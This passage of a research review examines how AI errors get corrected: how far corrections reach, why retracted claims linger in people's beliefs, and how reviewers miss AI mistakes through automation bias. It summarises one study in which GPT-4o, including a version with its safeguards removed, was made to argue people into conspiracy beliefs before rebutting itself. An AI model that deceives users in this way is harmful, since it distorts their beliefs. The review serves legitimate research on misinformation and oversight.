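This finding concerns only lag, so it gives limited support for releasing claims at once. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues examined 100 posts on which people had proposed notes but X had displayed none. These posts averaged nearly 1,000 replies each, and about a fifth of the replies were fact-checking. Readers see none of those replies unless they open the post, and even then they may read only the first few. Critical replies are also a poor sign that a post is wrong. They appeared within two hours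 under 79% of posts that had attracted no notes or requests for one, though they made up only about 1.5% of the comments there.

Some corrections do catch up with the error. Shao and colleagues mention that news organisations took less than an hour to correct false reports during Hurricane Sandy that the New York Stock Exchange had flooded. The claim was easy to check because anyone at the exchange could look at the floor. AI errors that are similarly easy to check, such as a wrong opening time or a false report of a resignation, may suit quick correction better than errors that take an expert half a day to work through.

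A late correction can also draw attention to the error. In Slaughter and colleagues' slowest group, where the note came more than 47 hours after the post, posts gained 13.6% more views, 27.0% more replies and 22.2% fewer likes after the note than they would have without it. The new viewers could see the note, but some of them would otherwise never have come across the claim. Posts with few reposts before the note often gained a few more afterwards. Mohammadi and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Valerie Wirtschafter and Sharanya Majumder in which users who received notes often gained followers, particularly if they had few to begin with. Leaving a false claim alone may do less harm than correcting it two days later if hardly anyone has seen it.

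### When a chatbot makes the error

A published correction can improve the answers that chatbots give later users, but the improvement is uneven. The charity Full Fact tested chatbots before and after publishing its own fact checks, and listed 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Five of those six were old errors that at least one model repeated, and the sixth was a new mistake by Grok about who was mayor of New York.

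Often some models changed their answer after a fact check and others did not. Three models accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant before the fact check, and only Grok still did afterwards. Four mistook a video of a September 2025 march for one of a May 2026 march, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still did afterwards. Google objected that the test used out-of-date models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Google model tested, made two of the five repeated errors.

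The improved answers often cited Full Fact's articles, so fact checks seem to reach chatbots that search the web. But some of the improvement may be chance. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. None repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions, but some gave outdated facts, and in a handful of cases a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent. A model that is wrong before a fact check and right afterwards may have answered differently only because it was asked on a different day. To measure the fact check's effect, testers would have to ask each question many times both before and after publication.

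Chatbots did better in another test. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes how the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked them about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, and they passed them on uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Most of Full Fact's examples, by contrast, were pictures and videos, which may be harder for a model to identify than a false story in words. Full Fact's reporters also asked their first questions just before they published their own fact checks, when a chatbot had less to find.

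A published fact check does not always keep later AI summaries accurate. In 2025, Full Fact's *Fact check* on Google Lens, a tool for searching with a picture, found that the tool's AI summaries gave false or misleading information about videos the charity had already debunked.

### Copies that the correction misses

An AI's error can also outlast its correction if the AI gives a source for it. When Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor over the city's priorities, one Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports. But it added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles of the kind Full Fact often debunks. ChatGPT wrongly matched a video of a fire near Glasgow Central station to footage of a named street in Tel Aviv, and gave an Israeli outlet and an exact date as the origin. If a user copied that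 reference into a post, the error would look well sourced, and the post would remain unchanged even if OpenAI later fixed ChatGPT's answer.

Invented legal citations can persist in the same way. The judges in *Noland* exposed the fabricated quotations in a published opinion, but nothing would alert someone who had already copied one from the lawyer's brief. Scientific publishing has a better system, because a journal can retract a faulty paper and attach a notice to it. That notice helps people who open the journal's page, but not someone who reads the findings in a chatbot's answer, if the model learned them before the retraction or from another article that cites the paper.

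Chatbot companies usually have no channel for correcting an answer given in a private conversation, so the person who got it isn't told about the error even if the company fixes the model within an hour. A company that stores conversations could create such a channel by searching them for a known error and notifying the people who received it, much like the alerts that X was planning for posts that later got a note. The search would be difficult because a model can word the same mistake in many ways, and some users would object to the company going through their conversations. This approach would also work only for errors that someone had reported.

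### The records that would settle it

Companies already hold many of the records needed to measure how far corrections travel. X could count the accounts that saw a false post before its note appeared, then count how many of them later saw the note. That would replace the rough estimate of 37% for correction reach with a measurement. X could also test how much alerts would increase that reach by sending them to a random half of these accounts.

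For chatbots, outside researchers would need a random sample of real answers, with users' details removed. They could check which answers were false, then count how many people who received a false answer later got the right one from the same chatbot. They would also have to ask users what they did with the answer and how soon. If most people who ask how much they can put into an ISA move their money within the hour, a notice the next day would come too late even if it reached all of them, so the company would have to catch the error before display. If most wait a week and nearly all would see a notice, the company could release the answer at once and correct it later with much less harm.

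## Whether people's beliefs recover after a correction

A correction can reach every reader of a false claim and still fail if those readers keep reasoning as though the claim were true. Psychologists have studied this for decades, mostly with claims written by people. More recently, they have run experiments in which an AI system makes the claim, corrects it, or both.

### The standard experiment

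Most experiments on the continued influence effect share one design. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) describes a typical version. People read a news report about a waterworks that shut down because of dead fish in the water. Early on, they read that a company had dumped toxic chemicals. Later, they read that there was no evidence against the company, which had complied with all standards. They then rate how far they agree with statements such as that the company should take responsibility. People typically still agree to some extent after reading the retraction.

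Two comparison groups show how much of the damage a retraction repairs. Suppose that people rate their agreement from 0 to 10. The average is 3 among people who never read the accusation, 7 among those who read it without a retraction, and 4 among those who read both. Then:

share of influence removed = (7 − 4) / (7 − 3) = 75%

The other 25% is the continued influence effect. A pre-release check that caught the accusation would have left everyone at 3.

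Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. On average, misinformation still had a small influence after it was corrected (a correlation of 0.05, only just distinguishable from zero). Corrections worked less well when the false claim came from a credible source or when people had encountered it several times, and better when whoever made the error also corrected it.

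### Why a retracted claim lingers

One explanation is that readers never fully include the retraction in their account of what happened. The dumped chemicals explain the dead fish, so a reader who stops believing in the chemicals no longer has a cause for the deaths. *Did he or didn’t he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) explains that such gaps are uncomfortable, and that people may prefer a complete but wrong account to a correct but incomplete one. A correction that supplies another cause, such as arson for a warehouse fire, fills the gap and works better.

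The other explanation is that people store both the claim and its correction. The claim comes to mind automatically, while recalling the correction takes effort and sometimes fails, especially as it fades from memory. Both explanations could be true. The remedy is a better-written correction if the first matters more, and reminders of the correction if the second does.

Hey and colleagues tested the first explanation on 435 people. The accusation and the retraction each came from either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. Some participants learned who the source was just before reading each statement, and others only afterwards. Those who found out afterwards could still have used the information when answering the questions, but they had already built their account of the event. The source's credibility affected people's final judgements only when they knew it in advance. The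 researchers also asked people partway through what they thought was going on, and the answers given after the retraction largely accounted for credibility's effect on the final judgements.

This favours the first explanation, although Hey and colleagues report some results it can't explain on its own. If the same holds for AI labels, a footer such as Apple's "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" may do little for someone who sees it after reading the summary.

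Repeating the error in a correction also helps. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 74 students as they read pairs of short news articles. Some corrections gave only the new cause of an event, such as lightning for a fire. Others first reminded readers that earlier reports had blamed arson. People read faster with the reminder, which suggests that it helped them connect the new information with the old. Wong and colleagues also review earlier experiments in which such reminders reduced the error's influence, and they found little support for the worry that repeating a falsehood makes people believe it more. Apple's release notes said that news summaries were unavailable but did not name any false headline, which is close to the opposite of what these findings support.

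### Claims that people give up completely

A retracted claim does not always keep influencing people. In three experiments, Mickelberg and colleagues had people form an impression of a man called John from 27 statements about his behaviour. Most were neutral, but one was damaging, for example that John had an affair with his best friend's wife. For some participants, a later statement retracted the damaging one. The retracted statement still lowered people's opinion of John in one experiment, but participants discounted it completely in the other two.

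One possible reason is that little else depended on the damaging statement. The researchers had added a related detail in each experiment (John and his wife met a marriage therapist), but most of the other statements made just as much sense without the affair. By contrast, the dumped chemicals explained the whole story about the waterworks. Existing beliefs may also help a false claim persist. Mickelberg and colleagues cite an earlier study of theirs in which a mistaken diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression continued to affect people's view of a patient after a clear retraction, perhaps because it fitted stereotypes they already held.

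AI errors probably vary in the same way. Someone who learns that the ISA allowance is £20,000 and not £25,000 can correct the number without changing anything else they believe. A wrong diagnosis is likely to be harder to undo if a doctor has already used it to explain a patient's symptoms.

### Tags before, during and after a headline

The best-known experiment on timing seems at first to support correcting claims after people have read them. Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, showed 2,683 people 36 headlines from social media, half of them true and half false, and asked them to rate each one's accuracy. Some people saw a "true" or "false" tag immediately before each headline, some saw it alongside, and some saw it immediately after giving their rating. A fourth group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again,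 this time without tags. Compared with the group that never saw tags, the number of headlines people misjudged changed as follows:

| When the tag appeared | Misjudged headlines a week later |
|---|---|
| Before the headline | 6.6% more in one experiment, 5.7% fewer in the other |
| During reading | 8.6% fewer |
| After the headline | 25.3% fewer |

For example, if people who saw no tags misjudged 12 of the 36 headlines, people who saw tags while reading would misjudge about 11, and people who saw them afterwards would misjudge about 9.

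People's refusal to change their minds doesn't fully explain why false claims persist. If it did, tags shown before the headline should have worked best, since those readers had no opinion to change yet. Brashier and colleagues conclude that people store both the claim and the correction, and that the correction fades. A tag that follows a guess is easier to remember because it gives readers feedback on their answer.

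But this doesn't justify exposing people to errors, because everyone in the experiment saw every headline. Even those who saw the tag first went on to read the false headline, which a pre-release check would have kept from them. The tags shown after the headline also appeared immediately, not hours later. Readers had just rated the headline, so the tag gave them feedback on their own judgement. Someone who glances at a lock screen may make no such judgement, and Brashier and colleagues expect late tags to have less of an advantage for people who scroll mindlessly. They also write that people would ideally not see misinformation at all, since a single exposure to a fake headline makes it seem truer.

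The advantage of tags shown after reading came largely from the true headlines. For the false ones, tags shown during and after reading reduced belief by similar amounts, and the difference could be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives no firm reason to correct an AI's error afterwards rather than label it as false on the screen.

### How long a correction can wait

Corrections outside the laboratory usually take hours or days to arrive. Rich and Zaragoza (2020), in *Correcting Misinformation in News Stories*, compared corrections made within minutes of a false report with corrections made two days later and found no evidence that the delay mattered.

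Corrections may work less well after a week's delay. In Jia (2024), *The effect of correction timing on the continued influence effect of misinformation*, 86 students in China read invented stories and saw the correction at once, a day later or a week later. When the correction supplied another explanation, the students who waited a week relied on the error in their reasoning more than the other two groups did. When the correction came from an authority instead, they relied on the error more than those who waited a day, but not clearly more than those who saw the correction at once. The delay mostly made no difference when Jia asked directly what the students believed. The groups were small, with 25 to 31 students each, and there was no uncorrected group for comparison. Corrections also worked less well after a time lag in the larger set of studies that Walter and Tukachinsky combined.

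On this evidence, a correction seen the next day probably repairs a reader's beliefs about as well as one seen within minutes. Community Notes often take most of a day to appear, but that delay probably does little harm, at least for readers who see the note before they act on the post.

### How long a correction lasts

The benefit of a correction wears off, and this may matter more than a delay of a few hours. In all three of Rich and Zaragoza's experiments, belief in the error rose again over the two days after the correction, even though people still remembered it.

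Chae, Groeling and Song (2026) followed beliefs for longer in two experiments with 6,983 people, reported in *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*. The first used real claims about American politicians that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. People who read a fact check changed their beliefs straight away, but most of the effect had gone within two weeks. The second experiment used two misleading claims, one about Medicare cuts under Donald Trump and the other about Kamala Harris's supposed support for defunding the police. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned*, the effect weakened after about five to seven days.

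Some participants in the second experiment later received reminders to think about whether the claims were accurate. The reminders did not repeat the full fact check, yet people who got them were more likely to hold on to the correction for up to two weeks. The explanation in Yonsei Comm SSK's *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026) is that people don't necessarily forget the truth, but it is no longer "top of mind". This fits Rich and Zaragoza's finding that belief in an error can return while people still remember the correction.

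Some corrections last longer. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) cites fact checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom that still had a detectable effect after two weeks. It also cites fact checks about Covid-19 whose effect disappeared within weeks. Political claims may be especially hard to correct lastingly, because people keep hearing them. By contrast, a saver who has learned the right ISA allowance is unlikely to come across the wrong one every day.

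### Warnings about AI

Many AI products carry a general warning that they make mistakes. In two experiments with 1,223 Americans, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested whether such warnings protect people (*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*). The researchers used ChatGPT to write misleading articles in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. People then rated how much they agreed with statements based on the theory. The article swayed them about equally whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or to a human author.

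In the first experiment, some people read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems can reproduce human biases and make things up before they read the article. Others saw ChatGPT's disclaimer after the article: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The passage lowered people's trust in AI-generated information by roughly 0.4 standard deviations, but they relied on the article just as much. The disclaimer had no significant effect on trust or reliance. The effect of each warning on reliance was below 0.1 standard deviations.

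The article in the second experiment contained invented experts and statistics. This time some people read a longer warning beforehand, some read a 77-word debunking afterwards, and some read both. The debunking told them that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading, and outlined the main criticisms of the theory. The article alone shifted people's answers by about 0.85 standard deviations compared with people who never read its arguments. The corrections had these effects:

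| What people read | Reduction in reliance (standard deviations) | Share of the article's influence removed |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before | 0.25 | 30% |
| Debunking after | 0.36 | 43% |
| Both | 0.65 | 76% |

Spearing and colleagues report the 0.25 and the 0.36. The other figures follow from their test results if the groups were equal in size. The warning's effect could be due to chance, while the debunking's probably was not. But the two effects did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that debunking works better than a warning.

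Only the combination brought people's beliefs back to a level the researchers could not distinguish from that of people who had never read the arguments. Even then, the groups of about 100 people were too small to rule out that about a quarter of the arguments' influence remained.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that the warning made people suspicious without telling them which arguments were wrong. Someone who knows little about economics can distrust ChatGPT and still have no reply when it cites a made-up professor's finding that tax breaks raised innovation by 30%. The debunking gave people something to replace the argument with. Its effect was smaller than the average for corrections in earlier research (0.36 against 0.82), perhaps because it did not answer every argument.

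People answered the questions after a one-minute puzzle, so the results don't show how long the protection lasts. Agreement with an economic theory is also partly opinion, and a disclaimer might work better against a plain factual error that readers can look up. Still, the result is discouraging for Apple's warning that summaries may change a headline's meaning, since that warning also doesn't identify which summary is wrong.

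### Corrections by chatbot

A chatbot can answer the particular reasons a person gives for believing something, which a printed correction can't do. Some of the largest recorded recoveries come from this kind of conversation. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, argue for a conspiracy theory that each participant was unsure about. The researchers then told participants that the AI had misled them, and the model rebutted its false claims one by one in a second conversation.

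With a version of GPT-4o that had its safeguards removed, belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale in the first conversation and fell by 19.2 in the second. With the standard version, it rose by 11.9 and fell by 15.4. Both groups ended up believing the theory less than at the start.

People can recover fully from an AI's false claims, at least for a few minutes. But Costello and colleagues tested a correction under favorable conditions. It came right after the error, addressed each false claim in turn, and followed an admission that the AI had deceived participants. The researchers did not test whether the recovery lasted.

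Jaidka and colleagues tested people again a week after correcting false claims and found no lasting benefit. They showed about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore real photographs with false captions. Some people got links to sources, some got a written explanation, and some had a five-step conversation in which a chatbot asked them about the picture, the caption and the evidence before giving its verdict. Immediately afterwards, only the chatbot group was significantly better than people who got no correction at telling true claims from false ones, by a tiny 0.097 standard deviations. All three kinds of correction made people slightly less willing to share the false claims.

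After a week, the chatbot group had lost its advantage. It had declined more than the other groups, although that difference could be due to chance. Jaidka and colleagues suggest that people trusted the chatbot's verdict without learning how to check a picture themselves.

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, report a similar pattern over a month. In three sessions, 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new items alone. Their accuracy rose by 21 percentage points while they had the chatbot's help. Their accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. The study had no group that did the same task without a chatbot, so tiredness, boredom or harder items might explain some of the decline. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people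 talked to the chatbot, did not fall significantly.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Costello and colleagues measured one belief that a person had just discussed at length. Rani and colleagues measured people's skill at judging items they had never discussed, and Jaidka and colleagues' follow-up also included such items. A chatbot may correct a particular belief well without making people better at spotting other falsehoods. Rani and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello and others in which conversations with a chatbot greatly and durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. It is still unclear how long a conversation's effect lasts when the false belief came from an AI.

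### When a chatbot corrects its own error

A chatbot that detects its own mistake can correct it in the same conversation. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people talked with a friendly chatbot called Drew. After some small talk, Drew made a false statement about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later in the session, a third of the participants read a correction on a web page, a third got it from an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry, and a third got it from Drew.

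All three corrections worked about equally well. On a seven-point scale, belief in the false statement fell by 2.6 points with the web page, 2.8 with Drew and 3.0 with Dr. Kerry, and the differences could easily be due to chance. But people rated Drew's trustworthiness higher when it corrected itself (5.6 out of 7) than when someone else corrected it (4.8). They also rated its expertise higher when it corrected itself.

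This gives companies a commercial reason to have chatbots admit errors, since they lose less of their users' trust when a chatbot corrects itself. Whether users benefit depends on how many errors the chatbot catches. Sen and Lee scripted both the error and the correction, so Drew never had to detect a mistake. A real chatbot that corrects one mistake in ten might earn the same extra trust, and its users would then be less likely to question the other nine. The study also lasted a single session, with no later test of what people believed.

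### The experiment nobody has run

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a saver she can pay £25,000 into an ISA this year. A disclaimer under the chat box probably won't stop her believing it, though it might make her more willing to accept a specific correction later. A label on the figure as she reads it would probably help. Once she has read the answer, she needs a message that identifies the wrong figure and gives the right one. The correction would probably work about as well the next morning as within ten minutes, unless she has already moved the money. If she doesn't plan to invest until the spring, a reminder shortly before then may do more good than a correction now.

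Much of this is inference from experiments on related questions. Rich and Zaragoza varied the delay before a correction, as did Jia, but they used written news and invented stories. Spearing and colleagues, Costello and colleagues, and Sen and Lee used false claims from AI, but they corrected them within minutes and tested people in the same session. None of these teams corrected a mistake that an AI system had actually made after minutes for some people and after hours or days for others.

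Researchers could fairly easily design such an experiment using harmless errors from real chatbot answers. They could show the errors to people who had asked a similar question, then send corrections after a randomly chosen delay of ten minutes, six hours or three days. They would ask people what they believed one day and two weeks after the correction. One group would get no correction until the study ended, and another would see only the right answer. Comparing the groups would show what share of the error's influence a correction removed at each delay, and how much more a pre-release check would have achieved.

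## Whether reviewers catch errors in AI answers they have already read

A pre-release check protects readers only if the checker notices the error, and checkers are as prone to anchoring and automation bias as anyone else. Most evidence on how often checkers catch errors comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's decision with a biopsy result or the judgment of senior colleagues.

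### Wrong labels on mammograms

In the best-known experiment, published in 2023 as *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had supplied the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

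| Radiologists | Chose the right category when the suggestion was right | Chose the right category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The figures in the last column are slightly lower than the catch rate, because a radiologist who rejected the suggested category but picked another wrong one had still noticed a problem. Dratsch expected the novices to do badly but was surprised by the drop among highly experienced radiologists, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

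The radiologists never read the images without suggestions, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. We therefore can't tell how many of the 12 images they would have read correctly alone. If those images were unusually hard, the suggestions caused only part of the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, adds that no patient's care depended on the answers and that systems in clinical use make far fewer than 12 errors in 40.

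An experiment with frequent AI errors misleads radiologists more often than a real system would in daily practice. But it may also overstate the share of errors they would catch in practice, because people tend to miss more of what they are searching for when it is rare. Wolfe, a professor at Harvard Medical School, noted this pattern for cancers in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). If the same holds for AI errors, a reviewer who sees one error in 100 outputs will catch a smaller share of errors than one who sees 12 in 40.

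### False alarms in brain scans

Experts resisted wrong advice better in a later study with a real AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine doctors looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans. Each doctor read every scan twice, with and without the AI's markings, at least four weeks apart. The AI's markings included at least one false alarm on half the scans.

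The three least experienced doctors were certain that there was no aneurysm at the falsely marked spots in 19 of 30 ratings without the AI, but in only seven with it. With the AI, they also recommended follow-up MRI scans 21 times instead of nine. The three most experienced doctors were certain in 19 of 30 ratings both with and without the AI. The middle group was certain in 18 ratings without the AI and 14 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

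The result may differ from that of the mammogram experiment partly because a false aneurysm alarm points to a particular spot. Half of these alarms marked a harmless loop in a vessel, which an expert can recognise by sight. A BI-RADS category sums up a whole image, so there may be no specific feature that would prove it wrong. But each group had only three doctors, so the result may not hold for experts in general.

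The AI also helped the novices find real aneurysms. They found 69% of them without it and all of them with it. A doctor who catches a false alarm may still not act on that judgement. Two of the nine doctors told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up the AI's findings for legal reasons even if they doubted them.

### Cancers the AI did not mark

When the AI overlooks a cancer, nothing on the screen prompts the reviewer to look again, whereas a false alarm at least gives them something to examine. Sánchez describes a 2026 study by Taib and others in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while a device tracked their eye movements. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. They also looked at those cancers less often and for less time when the AI had left them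 unmarked, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. Still, it suggests that people who check written claims can miss what was left out. An editor can look up a wrong date in an AI's summary of a report, but if the summary omits the report's main warning, every sentence in it may be correct, and the editor will find the error only by reading the report itself.

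### Pathologists under time pressure

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured how far experts move towards an AI's estimate. They showed 28 pathology experts 20 tissue images and asked what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Two weeks later, the experts estimated again with help from a working AI, which was accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half the images had a ten-second limit.

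The experts gave the AI's figure an average weight of 0.51, about halfway between ignoring it and adopting it. The weight was 0.48 without a time limit and 0.54 with one. Averaging two equally good and independent estimates usually improves on both, so a weight near a half is not necessarily a fault. The experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. But they also moved towards the AI's figure when it was inaccurate, though by less than when it was accurate.

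A smaller average error did not always mean a better decision. A common DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so an estimate on the wrong side of that threshold can lead to a misleading result. There were 38 estimates that moved from the right side to the wrong side when the AI's figure was wrong, and 29 that moved the other way when it was correct.

Rosbach and colleagues report those 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7%, because the experts made 560 estimates with the AI. The 560 include all the estimates for which the AI was on the right side of the line and there was no error to catch, so the rate doesn't mean that the experts caught 93% of the AI's errors. The study also had no group that repeated the task without AI, and some experts would probably have crossed the line the second time anyway.

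Time pressure made these reversals worse but not more common, with 19 in each condition. The experts' final figures in these cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points when they had ten seconds and 19 points when they had no limit. This fits the finding by Rastogi and colleagues that people reject fewer of an AI's false predictions when they have less time.

More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. In the model that Rosbach and colleagues fitted, someone with over 15 years' experience would give the AI about 0.18 less weight than someone with under five, although only two of the 28 pathologists had so little experience. Pathologists who had been sure of their own first estimates also relied on the AI less, but those who felt sure while using it relied on it more. A manager who asks reviewers whether they are confident in their checks may therefore get the most reassuring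 answers from those who rely on the AI most.

### Errors in written advice

Evidence about text is thinner. The closest test is a randomised trial by Qazi and others, published in 2026 and reviewed by Sánchez. The researchers gave 44 doctors six written cases and let them consult a language model's suggestions. For some doctors, the suggestions for three of the cases contained serious errors that the researchers had planted. These doctors reasoned less accurately than those who saw the unaltered suggestions, even though everyone had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped somewhat.

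Records from hospitals that use AI to draft replies to patients seem more encouraging at first. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of such drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that use was similarly low in other hospitals' pilots and that clinicians needed to edit nearly all the drafts before sending them.

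But neither figure is a catch rate, because a doctor may discard an accurate draft for being too long, or soften a draft's tone and leave a wrong dose in place. Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which drafts contained errors and counting how many of those errors reached the patient. Court records don't give a catch rate either, because cases such as *Noland* list only the fabricated citations that somebody found, and nobody knows how many others went unnoticed.

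### When a colleague gives the first opinion

Reviewers also miss errors made by people, so a fair test compares how they review AI first drafts with how they review human ones. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, using mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists reviewed each case after seeing a first opinion, which came at random from an AI or from one of five other radiologists. All the first opinions looked the same on screen, as boxes around suspicious areas. For half of the cases, the researchers told the reviewer whether a person or the AI had drawn the boxes.

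Overall, the reviewers withdrew 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) and found 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed (38%). Their odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI as when it came from a colleague. For example, a reviewer who overturned one in three of a colleague's errors would overturn one in two of the AI's.

Yet the final decisions were less accurate when the AI went first, at 80.8% compared with 85.0%, because the AI had given the reviewers more errors to fix. On its own it was right 74.0% of the time, while the five radiologists averaged 84.5%. The AI and the radiologists found similar shares of the cancers, but the AI raised many more false alarms. A high catch rate is therefore a poor reason to accept a less accurate first draft. If an AI makes 30 errors in 100 cases and a reviewer catches half, while a colleague makes 15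 and the reviewer catches a third, the AI's work would have 15 errors left and the colleague's would have ten.

The reviewers' suspicion of the AI also led them to dismiss 13 cancers that it had correctly marked, while they dismissed none that a colleague had marked. An organisation that tells its reviewers to be sceptical should therefore count the correct answers they reject as well as the errors they catch.

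These results seem to conflict with an earlier experiment, cited by Sánchez, in which the same wrong advice misled doctors about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. The results may differ because Sossavi and colleagues gave their reviewers a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes. Those reviewers did better when they knew who had given the first opinion. The AI's mistakes may also have looked different from a radiologist's. Reviewers corrected 63% of its false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those about benign lumps.

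### A label in the worklist

An AI can influence a reviewer before the review begins. In Germany's breast-screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites where radiologists could use an AI made by Vara. The AI labelled 57% of the examinations "normal", and this label appeared in the list from which radiologists picked their next case. They could then open the case in Vara's software or in their usual software, which had no AI.

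The researchers had not expected the "normal" label to affect which software radiologists used, but it did. Some radiologists read the "normal" cases in Vara's software and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious images. As a result, 59.4% of the cases in the AI group had a "normal" label, compared with 53.3% in the group read without AI. The researchers had to change their statistical analysis to correct for this. A radiologist who was counted as reading a case without AI might also have already known that the AI had not labeled it normal.

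Radiologists who opened a case in Vara's software spent a median of 16 seconds on it if it was labelled "normal" and 30 seconds if it had no label. Much of that difference is sensible, because the labelled cases were easier. But the radiologists may also have found fewer of the cancers that the AI had overlooked. Among examinations with a "normal" label, the published counts work out at 13 detected cancers per 100,000 in the AI group and 23 per 100,000 in the other group. Automation bias would produce this pattern, but the rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, and the radiologists chose which software to use, which may have made the groups different in other ways.

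Vara's software showed its alert for a suspicious case only after a radiologist had judged the case normal, which is a form of delayed display. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, and doctors then found 204 cancers.

The programme as a whole did better with AI. After the correction, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with it and 5.7 without it, while calling back about the same number of women for more tests. Sánchez reports a similar gain from MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women, where the rates were 6.4 and 5.0. Reviewers can miss many of an AI's errors and still do better with it than without it if it makes few errors and catches enough of theirs.

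### What raises the catch rate

Expertise has the most consistent support. More experienced doctors resisted wrong advice better in the mammogram and aneurysm studies, and relied less on the AI in the pathology study. But experts still accepted many wrong BI-RADS categories, and their skill may fade if they use AI all the time. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who look for growths in the bowel. In procedures done without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after. Something else may have changed over those months, but if using AI did weaken the doctors' skill, an organisation that relies on expert reviewers could gradually lose their expertise.

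More time probably helps reviewers, though the evidence comes from time limits of a few seconds. It helps only if they can use it to check something. Sánchez suggests that this is why doctors benefit from an AI that marks a spot on an image, which they can easily inspect, but showed no measurable gain in a trial where a language model offered whole diagnoses. To check a diagnosis, a doctor has to redo much of the reasoning. Sánchez presents this explanation as a hypothesis, and the trial did not test it. If it is right, a reviewer of written claims needs the source for each claim, open at the relevant passage. An AI's own explanation is a poor substitute, because a persuasive explanation can increase trust without helping anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

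Reviewers also need to know how often the AI is wrong and what it gets wrong, which they can't easily learn from their own cases. Hundreds of American hospitals used a system meant to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, they found that it missed two-thirds of cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so none of them could have worked out those figures. Dratsch recommends showing reviewers the AI's confidence in each answer and making them feel accountable for their decisions, but the mammogram experiment tested neither.

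An organisation could measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting known errors in their queues and counting how many they stop. Seeing errors more often might also keep reviewers alert. Before releasing the outputs to the public, the organisation would have to remove any planted errors that reviewers missed.

### A trial long enough for habits to form

Most of these experiments tested reviewers on a few dozen cases, while real reviewers may use the same AI for years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, looked at 274 randomised trials of people working with algorithms and found that only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes through repeated use. They divide the effect of an AI at any point in time into two parts:

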